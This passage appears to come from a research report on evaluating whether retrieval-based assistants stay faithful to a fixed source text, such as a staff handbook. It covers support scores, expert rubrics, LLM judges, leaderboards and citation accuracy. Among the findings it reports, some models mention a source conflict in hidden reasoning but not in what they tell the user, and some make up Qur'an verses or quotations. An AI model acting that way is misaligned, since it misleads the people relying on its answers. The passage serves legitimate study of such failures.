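The third option is an LLM judge, a language model that is given the passages and the claim and asked whether the passages support the claim. It can combine clauses and follow what "this" refers to. But it also has knowledge from training, and it tends to accept claims that are true but missing from the text. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested a judge on 84 summaries whose worst fault, according to human annotators, was true information that was absent from the article. The judge passed 50 of them. The general-knowledge answer about leave and illness has this fault, so a judge trained on some employment law might well pass it.

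### The five handbook answers, scored

The table gives the support score for each of the five handbook answers, assuming the checker compares each claim with the clauses and makes none of the mistakes just described.

| Answer | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful: clause 2 excludes you, clause 3 may help, the text doesn't settle it | 3 of 3 | 1.0 |
| Invented: ten days with a doctor's note | 0 of 2 | 0.0 |
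| Shallow: conditions apply, ask HR | 1 of 1 | 1.0 |
| Misapplied: you may carry over five days | 1 of 1 | 1.0 |
| General knowledge: the law lets you carry over leave lost to illness | 0 of 1 | 0.0 |

Three answers get full marks, but only one helps the employee. The shallow answer makes one claim, which is vague but true of the handbook, and its "ask HR" is advice rather than a claim. The misapplied answer repeats clause 1 almost word for word.

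The misapplied answer is unfaithful to the handbook as a whole, but the checker can't detect this. The checking prompt in *Ragas* contains the passages and the statements but not the question, so the model that gives the verdict doesn't receive the information about the employee's contract. Giving the checker the entire handbook might not help, since "you may carry over five days" would still match clause 1.

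The splitting step receives the question, so it could rewrite the claim as "a fixed-term employee may carry over five days", which clause 2 contradicts. Si and colleagues tried rewriting claims so that they could be understood on their own, and found that checkers performed almost the same. But they tested mostly on summaries and factual answers, where it seldom matters who is asking.

A support score therefore can't detect that an answer leaves out something important or applies a rule to the wrong person. It can even favour the worse answer. The faithful answer includes the claim that "the text does not say whether that reaches fixed-term staff", which no clause of the handbook states. If a checker rejects that claim because it finds no supporting sentence, the faithful answer's score drops to 2/3, below that of the answer that misapplies the rule.

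Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision but not recall, so a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts. Tamber and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that copied out the entire article would technically never hallucinate.

Es and colleagues add a second measure, answer relevance, meant to penalise incomplete answers. A language model writes several questions that the answer would fit, and the score is their average cosine similarity to the question the person asked. This would probably catch the shallow answer. But the misapplied answer, "you may carry over five days", would score well on relevance too, because it fits the question "How many days of leave may I carry over?", which is very close to what the employee asked.

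### Scoring against an expert's criteria

To detect an omission, a tester has to know what the answer should have contained. A rubric supplies this. For each question, an expert lists the points that a good answer must make, and a person or an LLM judge marks each point as met or not. For the employee's question, a personnel specialist might write three criteria:

1. The answer states that clause 2 excludes her from the five-day carry-over.
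2. It mentions that a line manager may approve more after long illness.
3. It makes clear that the handbook doesn't settle whether this covers fixed-term staff.

The faithful answer meets all three criteria, while the other four meet none, including the two with perfect support scores. If the assistant gave only the first sentence of the faithful answer, the support score would stay at 1.0, but the answer would meet only one criterion.

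Testers can add up the results in two ways. Suppose there are n questions, and the answer to question i meets kᵢ of its mᵢ criteria.

Loose score = (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

Strict score = (number of questions where kᵢ = mᵢ) / n

The loose score is the share of all criteria met, while the strict score is the share of questions where the answer met every criterion. Two assistants can have the same loose score but very different strict scores. In this example, each assistant answers four questions with five criteria per question.

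| | Criteria met on each question | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 5, 5, 5, 2 | 17/20 = 85% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Assistant B | 5, 4, 4, 4 | 17/20 = 85% | 1/4 = 25% |

Assistant A fails badly on one question. Assistant B omits something from three in four answers, and if the missing point is usually an exception, most people who rely on it will get wrong advice. The strict score is the better guide when people act on single answers, though it counts a missing detail the same as a missing exception. The scores of 63 to 90 per cent in the AI Act test by Virgolin and colleagues are strict scores.

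Strict scores also fall as rubrics get longer. If an assistant has an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, it will meet all of them 59 per cent of the time with five criteria (0.9⁵) and 35 per cent of the time with ten (0.9¹⁰). Real omissions tend to cluster, so the drop is usually smaller, but strict scores from rubrics of different lengths still aren't comparable.

A careful tester would use both rubrics and support scores, because rubrics have gaps too. An answer that made all three points and then added an invented requirement for a doctor's note would get full marks, unless the expert had included a criterion against invented conditions. A model could also meet every criterion for a question about a public statute by answering from memory. And someone has to write the rubric before the test, so unlike a support score, it can't be used to grade answers to the questions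 that employees send in each day.

### How often do LLM judges agree with people?

Es and colleagues reported that their faithfulness score agreed with human annotators 95 per cent of the time, but the test was easy. They took 50 Wikipedia pages about events too recent to be in ChatGPT's training data, and had ChatGPT answer a question about each page twice, once with the page's introduction and once without it. The score only had to be higher for the answer that the annotators picked as more faithful, and the answer written without the introduction was bound to contain a lot of guesswork.

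FaithBench, a set of summaries that people have checked for hallucinations, is much harder. It has 75 articles, chosen because automatic checkers had disagreed on them, each with summaries by ten language models. Annotators labelled unsupported or contradictory information as unwanted, true information that wasn't in the article as benign, and unclear cases as questionable. Tamber and colleagues tested checkers on the summaries that were either consistent with the article or had an unwanted hallucination. They measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50 per cent. It is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a checker catches and the share of faithful summaries that it passes.

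| Checker | FaithBench | Average over four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, a small trained checker | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck 7B, a larger trained checker | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 65.9% | 76.6% |
| o3-mini as judge | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| o3-mini as judge, with human-labelled examples (FaithJudge) | 84.0% | – |

HHEM helped to select the difficult articles, so its FaithBench score is probably lower than it should be. Even so, none of the checkers that were given no examples did well. FaithJudge, the method that Tamber and colleagues propose, shows the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the hallucinations. On FaithBench, the judge was given nine such summaries before grading the tenth. The examples helped less when the judge graded answers to questions, a task closer to what an assistant does. Balanced accuracy there rose from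 81.6 to 85.4 per cent.

Collecting labelled examples for every new article takes a lot of work. An assistant built on a fixed text should need less, because the source stays the same and users ask many of the same questions. People could label a few answers to each common question once and reuse those labels, although nobody seems to have tested this on a handbook or a statute.

FaithJudge, with a balanced accuracy of 84 per cent, still makes many mistakes. It missed 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 that were consistent. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are unfaithful, and the judge makes mistakes at the same rates. It will catch 81 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 120 of the other 900. The measured share of unfaithful answers will be a fifth, when the true share is a tenth, and most of the flagged answers will be faithful.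 FaithBench is unusually hard, so the error rates should be lower on ordinary answers, but if the measured hallucination rate is only a few per cent, most of the flagged answers could easily be the judge's mistakes.

The builder could set the judge to flag an answer only when its confidence is very high, but it would then miss more unfaithful answers. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured this tradeoff using language models trained to detect hallucinations in RAG answers. At the normal threshold, a judge that reasoned in writing before each verdict caught 82.9 per cent of hallucinated answers but also flagged 17.3 per cent of faithful ones. When the threshold was set to flag at most 1 per cent of faithful answers, it caught only 35.4 per cent of hallucinated ones. Reasoning improved the judge's overall accuracy but also gave its wrong verdicts near-certain confidence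 scores, so a higher threshold couldn't filter them out. Judges that didn't reason first generally caught more hallucinated answers at the 1 per cent setting.

An automatic checker's average score is more reliable than its individual verdicts. The automatic version of FActScore came within 2 percentage points of the score people gave a model. It could do this even with a fair number of wrong verdicts, because a claim wrongly passed cancels out one wrongly failed. That accuracy is good enough for comparing two versions of an assistant, but it doesn't justify trusting the verdict on a single answer that an employee is about to act on.

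Newer judges score higher. Si and colleagues compared checkers on 12 datasets using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that reflects how well a checker identifies both faithful and hallucinated claims. GPT-4o scored 76.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 86.1. Their own checker, FaithLens, scored 86.4, although it is small enough to run on a single graphics card. Checking 1,200 claims cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. The researchers used a cleaned version of the data because an earlier study had found that 9.1 per cent of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6 per cent had the wrong label. Cleaning makes the comparison fairer, but ambiguous cases like clause 3 are common in real rule books, and a score on clean data doesn't show how a checker handles them.

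Splitting answers into claims, which FActScore and *Ragas* rely on, makes little difference when the checker is strong. When Si and colleagues split their test claims into atomic facts, FaithLens gained 0.2 points and GPT-5.2 lost 0.2. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, GPT-4o did slightly better when it judged the whole summary at once. Splitting is still useful for showing a builder which claim failed.

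LLM judges also have biases unrelated to the source. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 39 models for the German public sector, cites earlier findings that judges can be swayed by the order of the answers, prefer longer answers and favour their own. It therefore combines LLM judges with measures based on word overlap and embeddings, and checks whether a judge gives the same grade twice and whether different judges agree. These checks are useful, but judges that agree can all be making the same mistake. Self-preference may be a smaller problem than people fear. When Tamber and colleagues had three models rank a set of models that included themselves, Gemini 2.0 Flash put o3-mini narrowly ahead of itself, while the other two judges put Gemini first.

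Agreement with people is also limited, because people disagree with one another. Freelancers who checked biographies for Min and colleagues agreed on the labels for 88 to 96 per cent of facts, depending on which model wrote the biographies. Tamber and colleagues also found some plainly wrong labels in FaithBench.

### The public leaderboards

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, has run a public hallucination leaderboard since 2023. Each model summarises a set of articles, and the company's own checker, HHEM, scores every summary from 0 to 1, counting anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. In the original version, half the articles had fewer than about 217 words, so the test was closer to condensing a short news item than to answering from a long handbook. Among the ten models in FaithBench, HHEM ranked 16 of the 45 possible pairs in the opposite order from people, while FaithJudge,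 another automated checker, did so for six.

Vectara now also runs a leaderboard based on FaithJudge, which includes answering questions from supplied passages. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives these hallucination rates for some of the models on it, as of November 2025:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
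| GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.7% |

The developers of all six models have since released newer ones. The rates are also higher than a builder should expect in ordinary use, because the test is weighted towards difficult material. For the part that goes beyond FaithBench, Tamber and colleagues kept only sources on which at least one of the original models had hallucinated.

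FACTS Grounding, the test by Jacovi and colleagues at Google, is closer to the situation of an assistant that has the whole text in its prompt. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it has 1,719 tasks on documents of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Google keeps half of the tasks private so developers can't train on them. Three judges from different companies grade each response.

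When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the leaderboard, an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest score, 83.6 per cent. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) included a second version of the test in a suite of four. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62 per cent on this version and GPT 5.1 scored 50. The second version uses better judges, so its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones and don't mean that models became less faithful.

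A high rank on either leaderboard is a reasonable basis for choosing a model, since it shows that the model mostly keeps to a text it is given. But both leaderboards provide the right document, so they don't test whether an assistant can find it. FACTS Grounding also leaves out tasks that need complex reasoning, which may well include deciding whether an exception in one clause applies to a rule in another.

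## Why does the assistant say things the text does not say?

A model draws on both the passages and what it learned in training, and the finished sentence doesn't show which parts came from which source. Suppose the assistant tells the employee that her line manager can approve more leave after a long illness if she sends in a doctor's note. The manager's power to approve the leave comes from clause 3, and the doctor's note requirement probably comes from other employers' handbooks in the training data, but she reads both as one rule.

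Models add unsupported material for several reasons, and a builder who mistakes one for another will repair the wrong part of the system.

### Filling a gap in the passages

Sometimes the passages don't contain the answer, either because the search missed the relevant clause or because the text doesn't cover the point. Clause 3 sets no maximum, so if the employee asks how many extra days her manager can approve, the right answer is that the handbook gives no figure. But in most of the writing that models learn from, a specific answer follows a specific question, so a model can easily answer "up to ten days" instead. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes research from 2025 in which strong models often hallucinated rather than abstained when the passages were insufficient.

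Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, tried to measure how often models go beyond their passages. They split 1,500 medical questions into 11,007 sub-questions and retrieved five passages for each. Three models answered every sub-question from the passages alone, from the passages and their own knowledge, and with no passages. If a model failed with the passages alone but succeeded in either of the other two conditions, the researchers labelled the evidence "overridden". This happened for 28.4 per cent of the medical sub-questions and 42.3 per cent of those in a second set based on Wikipedia. They conclude that the main problem is getting models to use evidence, rather than retrieving it.

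The label doesn't support that conclusion very well. A model restricted to the passages will also fail when they cover the right subject but lack the fact it needs. If it then answers correctly from memory, it has filled a gap rather than overridden the text. For GPT-4o mini, the study classed 34.4 per cent of medical sub-questions as overridden and only 0.2 per cent as cases where retrieval found nothing relevant. A rate that low would require remarkably good retrieval. People who traced errors by hand for Leung and colleagues attributed only a quarter to the writing stage. Many of the "overridden" cases are probably failed searches. GPT-4o mini and the other two models in the study that used the label, Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also old and fairly weak.

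One of the study's examples shows how mixing the passages with the model's own knowledge can go wrong. The question was about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier, and the expected answer was Serb. GPT-4o mini gave that answer when it had no passages and declined to answer when restricted to the passages. When allowed to combine them with its own knowledge, it answered "Bosnian".

### When the text contradicts the model

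A text can also conflict with what the model learned in training, and early experiments suggested that the model would often answer from its training instead. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two experiments. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models ignored the passage about 47 per cent of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues wrote fluent new passages in support of a wrong answer, and models followed them about 96 per cent of the time. In Jeripity Venkata's explanation, a passage with a swapped name looks wrong because the rest of it still describes the original person, while a passage written from scratch doesn't have this flaw.

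Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. Each question came with a one-sentence "document" that named the wrong person or thing. The table shows how often the models gave the document's answer. The last two columns come from a set of 100 questions.

| Model | Document alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
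|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

The instruction to use only the given text made more difference than anything else in the experiment. This is good news for builders, because an assistant with a fixed text nearly always has that instruction. If the handbook allows five days and the model learned that ten is normal, the evidence suggests the model will report five.

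The second column shows that a model that had already given an answer was more likely to keep it, particularly on well-known subjects, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the document's answer only 71 to 72 per cent of the time. If an agentic assistant answered the employee's first question without searching and looked up the handbook only when she followed up, it could be less likely to accept what the handbook says. An instruction to use only the document might prevent this.

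The test was easy in two respects. A single sentence leaves no room for misreading, and without a document the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so the document often contradicted only a guess. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They chose 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics that each of their five models answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. A language model then wrote a convincing document supporting a wrong answer to each question.

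GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models received these documents with no instruction about which source to trust. In a multiple-choice version of the test, they adopted the document's wrong answer in most cases, although GPT and Claude did so less often than the others. Across this test and two older ones, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning, which chat interfaces often hide, than in the explanation they gave the user.

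An assistant built on a fixed text does what its builder asked when it follows the document. The employee would benefit from a warning that clause 2 may conflict with employment law, but these results suggest that an assistant will often leave this out even if the model has the relevant knowledge.

The models did resist plainly absurd claims. When Luo and colleagues had models draft realistic documents from the false material, such as leaflets or blog posts, nearly all flagged a conflict if the material was highly implausible, but only about a quarter did so for the most plausible material. A fixed text may contain rules that look wrong to a model because they are unusual or very old. A model may therefore be most likely to follow its training instead of the text where the text departs furthest from common practice, which is also where a reader most needs the actual text. Neither experiment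 tested this on a real rule book, and a firm instruction might be enough to prevent it.

### Explanations that need more than the search found

More often, knowledge from training enters an answer without contradicting the text. A useful explanation includes background, but a standard RAG system searches only for the question as the user typed it. For example, a student who asks what "dependency injection" means in programming also needs to know what a dependency is. If the retrieved passages don't explain that, the model will supply the explanation from its training.

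Francesco Sovrano and Alberto Bacchelli studied this in *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. They built assistants on three programming textbooks, which are among the closest examples of a single fixed text in this research. The books cover Java (773 pages), Python (244 pages) and Pharo, a less common language (376 pages). For each book, they took the 30 most viewed suitable questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, leaving out those beyond the book's scope. Six models answered all 90 questions with and without retrieval. With retrieval, each question came with up to ten chunks of the book, each up to 150 tokens long.

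To measure how closely the answers followed the textbook, a program split each answer into clauses, each with a subject, a verb and usually an object. It counted a clause as supported if its embedding had a similarity of at least 0.7 to the embedding of any textbook clause. Without retrieval, the median answer had no supported clauses. With retrieval, the median share of supported clauses was as follows:

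| Model | Supported clauses with retrieval |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 33.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 29.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o | 22.2% |

Much of the unsupported material was in examples that the models added. GPT-4o recommended a component called UTF8TextConverter when asked how to read a file with a particular encoding in Pharo. The advice may well work, but the Pharo book never mentions that component.

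The larger models often kept less closely to the books than the smaller ones, but this sometimes prevented mistakes. One question was about the difference between "self" and "yourself" in Smalltalk, the language that Pharo is based on. The search missed the book's few references to "yourself", and the smaller models wrongly answered that "yourself" didn't exist. The larger models usually avoided this error by drawing on what they had learned in training.

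The percentages in the table aren't reliable, because the similarity measure probably rejects many claims that the book supports in different words. Without retrieval, the median was zero, even though the answers were generally correct and the researchers had kept only questions that the books cover. A correct explanation of how to turn text into a number in Java should share some content with a 773-page Java textbook. With retrieval, the average similarity was between 0.6 and 0.7, just below the cut-off, so a slightly lower cut-off would have given much higher scores. The measure can also wrongly accept a clause that reverses the book's meaning.

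The comparison between answers with and without retrieval has the same weakness. A model given ten passages tends to reuse their wording, which raises the similarity even if the content of its answer is the same. So the rise from zero to between 22 and 40 per cent is partly due to the reused wording.

The prompt may also have encouraged additions. It required the models to combine the most relevant chunks, cite a page for every statement and provide examples if needed, but it didn't forbid outside knowledge. Models responded strongly to "use only the document" in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, so a stricter prompt would probably have reduced these additions. All six models also date from 2024 or earlier. The study is good evidence that models add their own background and examples, but weak evidence of how much a current assistant adds.

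### Searching for the questions behind the question

Sovrano and Bacchelli propose a remedy based on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's account of explanation. In this account, a person who explains something answers both the question asked and the unspoken questions the listener needs answered to understand it. If the model is going to answer the unspoken questions anyway, the system should search the book for answers to them too. Sovrano and Bacchelli call this method chain-of-illocution prompting.

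1. Before anyone uses the assistant, a language model reads every paragraph of the book and writes down the questions that the paragraph answers. This produced 40,737 questions for the Java book alone.
2. When a user asks something, the system picks the 25 stored questions that are most similar to it. It also adds simple ones of the form "What is X?", using terms from the user's question.
3. It searches the book for passages that answer each of these and drops any question for which it finds none.
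4. It keeps the five questions with the best-matching passages and gives them to the model, along with the passages, the original question and the passages found for that.

The five additional questions for "What is dependency injection?" included what a dependency is in the context of classes and what the Dependency Inversion Principle is.

The share of supported clauses rose by an average of 34 per cent of its previous value. The median went from 33.3 to 54.5 per cent for Llama 3 8B and from 40 to 51.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o's increase was small enough to be due to chance. Even with the best model, nearly half of the clauses in a typical answer still had no close match in the book. Part of the gain may have come from longer prompts, since each additional question brought its own passages. The researchers report that changing the number of passages made little difference in the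 plain system, but they didn't test the same amount of text without the additional questions.

The method could help with the employee's question about carrying over eight days. The answer depends on what the staff handbook means by a "long illness", and a separate search for that phrase might find a definition in the chapter on sick pay. If the handbook doesn't define it, the search adds nothing, and the model could still write "more than four weeks" because that is the usual threshold in British guidance.

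Sovrano and Bacchelli tested whether users would dislike the more bookish answers. They recruited 220 people with programming experience and kept the ratings of 165, after excluding those who had rushed or had given everything top marks. Each participant compared three answers to each of six questions, one written without retrieval, one with plain retrieval and one with the additional questions. They rated each answer from 0 to 10 for satisfaction, relevance and correctness, and could see the answer that Stack Overflow users had accepted as correct. Ratings for the answers written with the additional questions weren't significantly lower than for those written with plain retrieval.

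Neither kind of retrieval got significantly higher ratings than no retrieval. People liked answers that had no measurable connection to the textbook about as much as answers that drew on it. This is understandable, because the models could already answer these popular questions well, and the researchers had removed the page references before showing the answers. Builders can therefore learn very little about faithfulness from user satisfaction, and the employee would probably also rate the answer with the invented ten days of leave highly.

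### Interpretation presented as the source's own

A model can also keep to the facts in a text and still add an interpretation. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found this in a test of tools that journalists use to question documents. They collected 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States, mostly news articles and legal papers. They asked three tools five questions, from very broad to very specific, giving them 10, 100 or all 300 documents. ChatGPT (running GPT-5) and Google's NotebookLM searched the documents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had them all in its prompt.

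One of the researchers checked every sentence for hallucinations, which the study defines as plausible but unsupported statements. The table's last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with so few answers. This column isn't in the paper.

| Tool | Answers with a hallucination | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 2 of 15 | 13% | 4–38% |
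| ChatGPT | 6 of 15 | 40% | 20–64% |
| Gemini | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% |
| All three | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18–45% |

The paper seems to have swapped the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini. According to its methods section, ChatGPT produced ten answers because it accepted no more than 100 documents, and the reported totals for individual hallucinations add up only if that count is right. The rate is 40 per cent for both tools either way.

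Hagar and colleagues suggest that NotebookLM did better because it cites its sources, and they advise newsrooms that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt. The sample is too small to support that advice. If all three tools were equally prone to hallucination, a gap at least this large between NotebookLM and the other two would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because all 40 answers came from the same five questions. The researchers describe their findings as directional.

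The types of error are more informative than the rates. Some answers described a document in ways that it didn't support, for example as "written for a general audience". Others presented an opinion as fact, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers, expressed at a hearing. The paper concludes that models invent interpretations rather than facts, but this slightly understates the problem, because several of the hallucinations included made-up quotations, and ChatGPT presented the possible TikTok ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim that did not appear in the document it cited.

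Both kinds of interpretation probably come from ordinary writing habits. Writers often open a summary by explaining what the document is for, and drop phrases such as "the senator argued" to save space. The researchers also invited judgments about the documents by asking, in their second question, for a summary of the "top 5 comprehensive" ones.

The evidence comes from a collection of 300 documents by many authors, so an assistant could lose track of who said what far more often than with a staff handbook by one author. But a single text can also contain different voices and degrees of certainty. A clinical guideline may suggest a treatment on weak evidence, and an assistant may report that patients should have it. The Book of Job contains long speeches by Job's friends, whom God later rebukes for not speaking rightly, so a line from one of those speeches isn't necessarily what the book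 teaches. With the handbook, an assistant could change "line managers may approve more" to "your line manager will approve more". It might also add that clause 3 exists to protect people who have been seriously ill, which is a reasonable guess, but the handbook gives no reasons for its rules.

Looking up the clause is not enough to catch this kind of error or a misapplied rule. A reader has to compare the exact strength of the assistant's statement with that of the clause.

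### Famous wording, slightly wrong

Very well-known texts pose a separate problem because the model has already learned much of their wording. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses religious texts and popular books to test what models have memorised, since such works appear in any large body of training data, often several times. The Bible copies in that data include many translations that differ by a few words, so a model quoting from memory can easily start in one translation and switch to another.

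In an informal test, benkaiser asked several models from 2024 for John 3:16 in the New International Version, where God gives "his one and only Son". The King James Version has "his only begotten Son". Llama 3.3 70B produced "his one and only begotten Son", which is in neither. Both translations contain the word "only", and after it the model switched to the King James wording. Most of the other models quoted the verse correctly.

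The best-known figures on misquotation come from Bobby Gruenewald, founder of YouVersion, whose Bible app has more than a billion downloads. In an interview reported in Christian Today's *AI still too inaccurate when it comes to Scripture, says YouVersion founder*, he said that the best model "misquotes Scripture at least 15% of the time", even with the most popular translations, and that some models do so as much as 60 per cent of the time. Australian Prayer Network's *AI’s Bible Misquotes Range From 15% to 60%* repeated the figures in March 2026.

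These numbers are hard to interpret. The Christian Today report doesn't name the models or say how many verses YouVersion tested. It mentions that some of the errors may be commas or small changes of wording, which Gruenewald considers serious in a translation of Scripture. It also doesn't say whether the models could look verses up, though Gruenewald's reference to the "most indexed" translations suggests a test of memory. An assistant that retrieves the verse first should do considerably better.

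A model can misquote a verse 15 per cent of the time even if it gets almost every word right. John 3:16 has 26 words in the New International Version. If a model chose each word correctly 99.4 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole verse right in 0.994²⁶, or about 86 per cent, of attempts. If it chose each word correctly 96.5 per cent of the time, it would misquote the verse in about 60 per cent of attempts. Real errors are not independent, since they cluster where translations differ, but the calculation shows why a model can sound fluent in Scripture and still often fail an exact test.

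Gruenewald repeated his concern in November 2026 in a Christianity Today interview, *YouVersion’s Biggest Problem Is Claude, ChatGPT Misquoting the Bible* (2026). According to a German summary, *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* (2026), YouVersion is working with AI companies on benchmarks for how accurately AI quotes the Bible. It built a prototype chatbot some years ago but didn't consider it reliable enough to release. Its app uses AI to find suitable verses, for instance for someone who is grieving, but then displays the Bible text itself. YouVersion also has a stake in this debate because it supplies a tool that has let ChatGPT users look up verses since February 2026, according to Roast's *Bible* (2026), an entry in a directory of ChatGPT apps.

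Models also misquote texts other than the Bible, and their errors can go well beyond a wrong word. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) cites an earlier study in which some models, mainly open ones, made up verses of the Qur'an to justify their answers. A reader who doesn't know the text by heart is unlikely to notice, because the invented verses have the right style.

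Putting the text in the prompt reduces the need for memory but doesn't guarantee exact quotation. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested models on transcripts of parent-teacher conversations, which no model could have memorised. Each model had to list the parents' concerns and give a quotation for each. DeepSeek-V3.2 copied 95 per cent of its quotations exactly, but GPT-5.4 copied only 47 per cent, or 59 per cent ignoring punctuation. The test used only ten transcripts, and its instructions asked for the parents' own words but didn't say quotations had to be exact. A builder who needs exact wording would have to ask for it explicitly or have a program copy the passage from the source.

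## Does a citation show that the answer rests on the text?

Many assistants attach a reference to each statement. An employee who reads "Staff can carry over five days (clause 1)" will probably assume that the assistant got the rule from clause 1. She is right only if the handbook has a clause 1, the clause supports the statement, and the assistant used the clause when writing it.

| Answer and citation | Does the passage exist? | Does it support the claim? | Did the model use it? |
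|---|---|---|---|
| "Staff can carry over ten days (clause 7)" | No | No | No |
| "Staff can carry over ten days (clause 3)" | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| "Staff can carry over five days (clause 1)", remembered from other handbooks | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Staff can carry over five days (clause 1)", taken from the clause | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two answers look identical to the employee, and reading clause 1 won't tell her which one she has.

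Models that cite the open web sometimes invent addresses, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share of fabricated addresses at 3 to 13 per cent. With a fixed text, a program can easily check that a cited passage exists by comparing its clause number with the list of clauses, and reject the citation if the number isn't there.

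Checking that a cited passage supports an answer is harder than checking that the passage exists, because a real passage can be the wrong one. For example, assistants have cited the wrong sub-paragraph of the EU AI Act, and legal research tools have cited real sources that don't support the tools' answers.

### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically. It splits an answer into sentences and uses an entailment model to check whether the cited passages support each one.

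Citation recall = sentences that their cited passages fully support / all sentences

Citation precision = citations that contribute support / all citations

For recall, the checker reads all the passages cited for a sentence together. A sentence without a citation scores 0. For precision, a citation scores 0 if its sentence has a recall of 0. It also scores 0 if it is irrelevant, meaning that it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence just as well without it.

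Suppose the assistant gives the employee three sentences with five citations.

| Sentence | Clauses cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fixed-term staff can't carry over the five unused days." | 1 and 2 | 1 | Clause 1: 1. Clause 2: 1 |
| "A line manager may approve more after long illness." | 2 and 3 | 1 | Clause 2: 0. Clause 3: 1 |
| "You must send in a doctor's note." | 3 | 0 | Clause 3: 0 |

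Citation recall is 2/3 (0.67) and citation precision is 3/5 (0.6). The first sentence needs both of the clauses it cites. Clause 3 alone supports the second sentence, so its citation of clause 2 is irrelevant.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support. If the handbook also had a summary page with the whole rule for fixed-term staff, and the first sentence cited both that page and clause 1, clause 1 would count as irrelevant even though it contains half the rule. Other tests are even stricter and accept only one passage as correct. Long documents, including handbooks and statutes, often repeat facts, and *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) shows that these tests distort citation scores by marking all but one location of a repeated fact as wrong.

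Like support scores, citation scores don't detect a misapplied rule. "You may carry over five days (clause 1)" gets full marks for recall and precision.

In 2023, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6 per cent and a citation precision of 72.5 per cent on ALCE's factual questions. Newer models are still much less reliable at citing evidence than at answering questions. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDF documents averaging 41 pages. Each model had to answer the question and draw a box around the evidence on the page.

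| Model | Answer score | Answer and citation both right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

Drawing a box is harder than naming a clause, and a model could find the right paragraph but place the box badly. The answer score is also an average of grades from 0 to 5, rescaled to 100, so the gap between the columns is only a rough measure. But Qwen3.6-Plus answered about as well as GPT-5.4 and cited far worse, so a builder can't judge a model's citations by how well it answers.

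### Answering first and citing afterwards

A model writes from left to right and usually puts the citation after the claim. It may therefore draw the claim from its training and then cite a passage that fits it.

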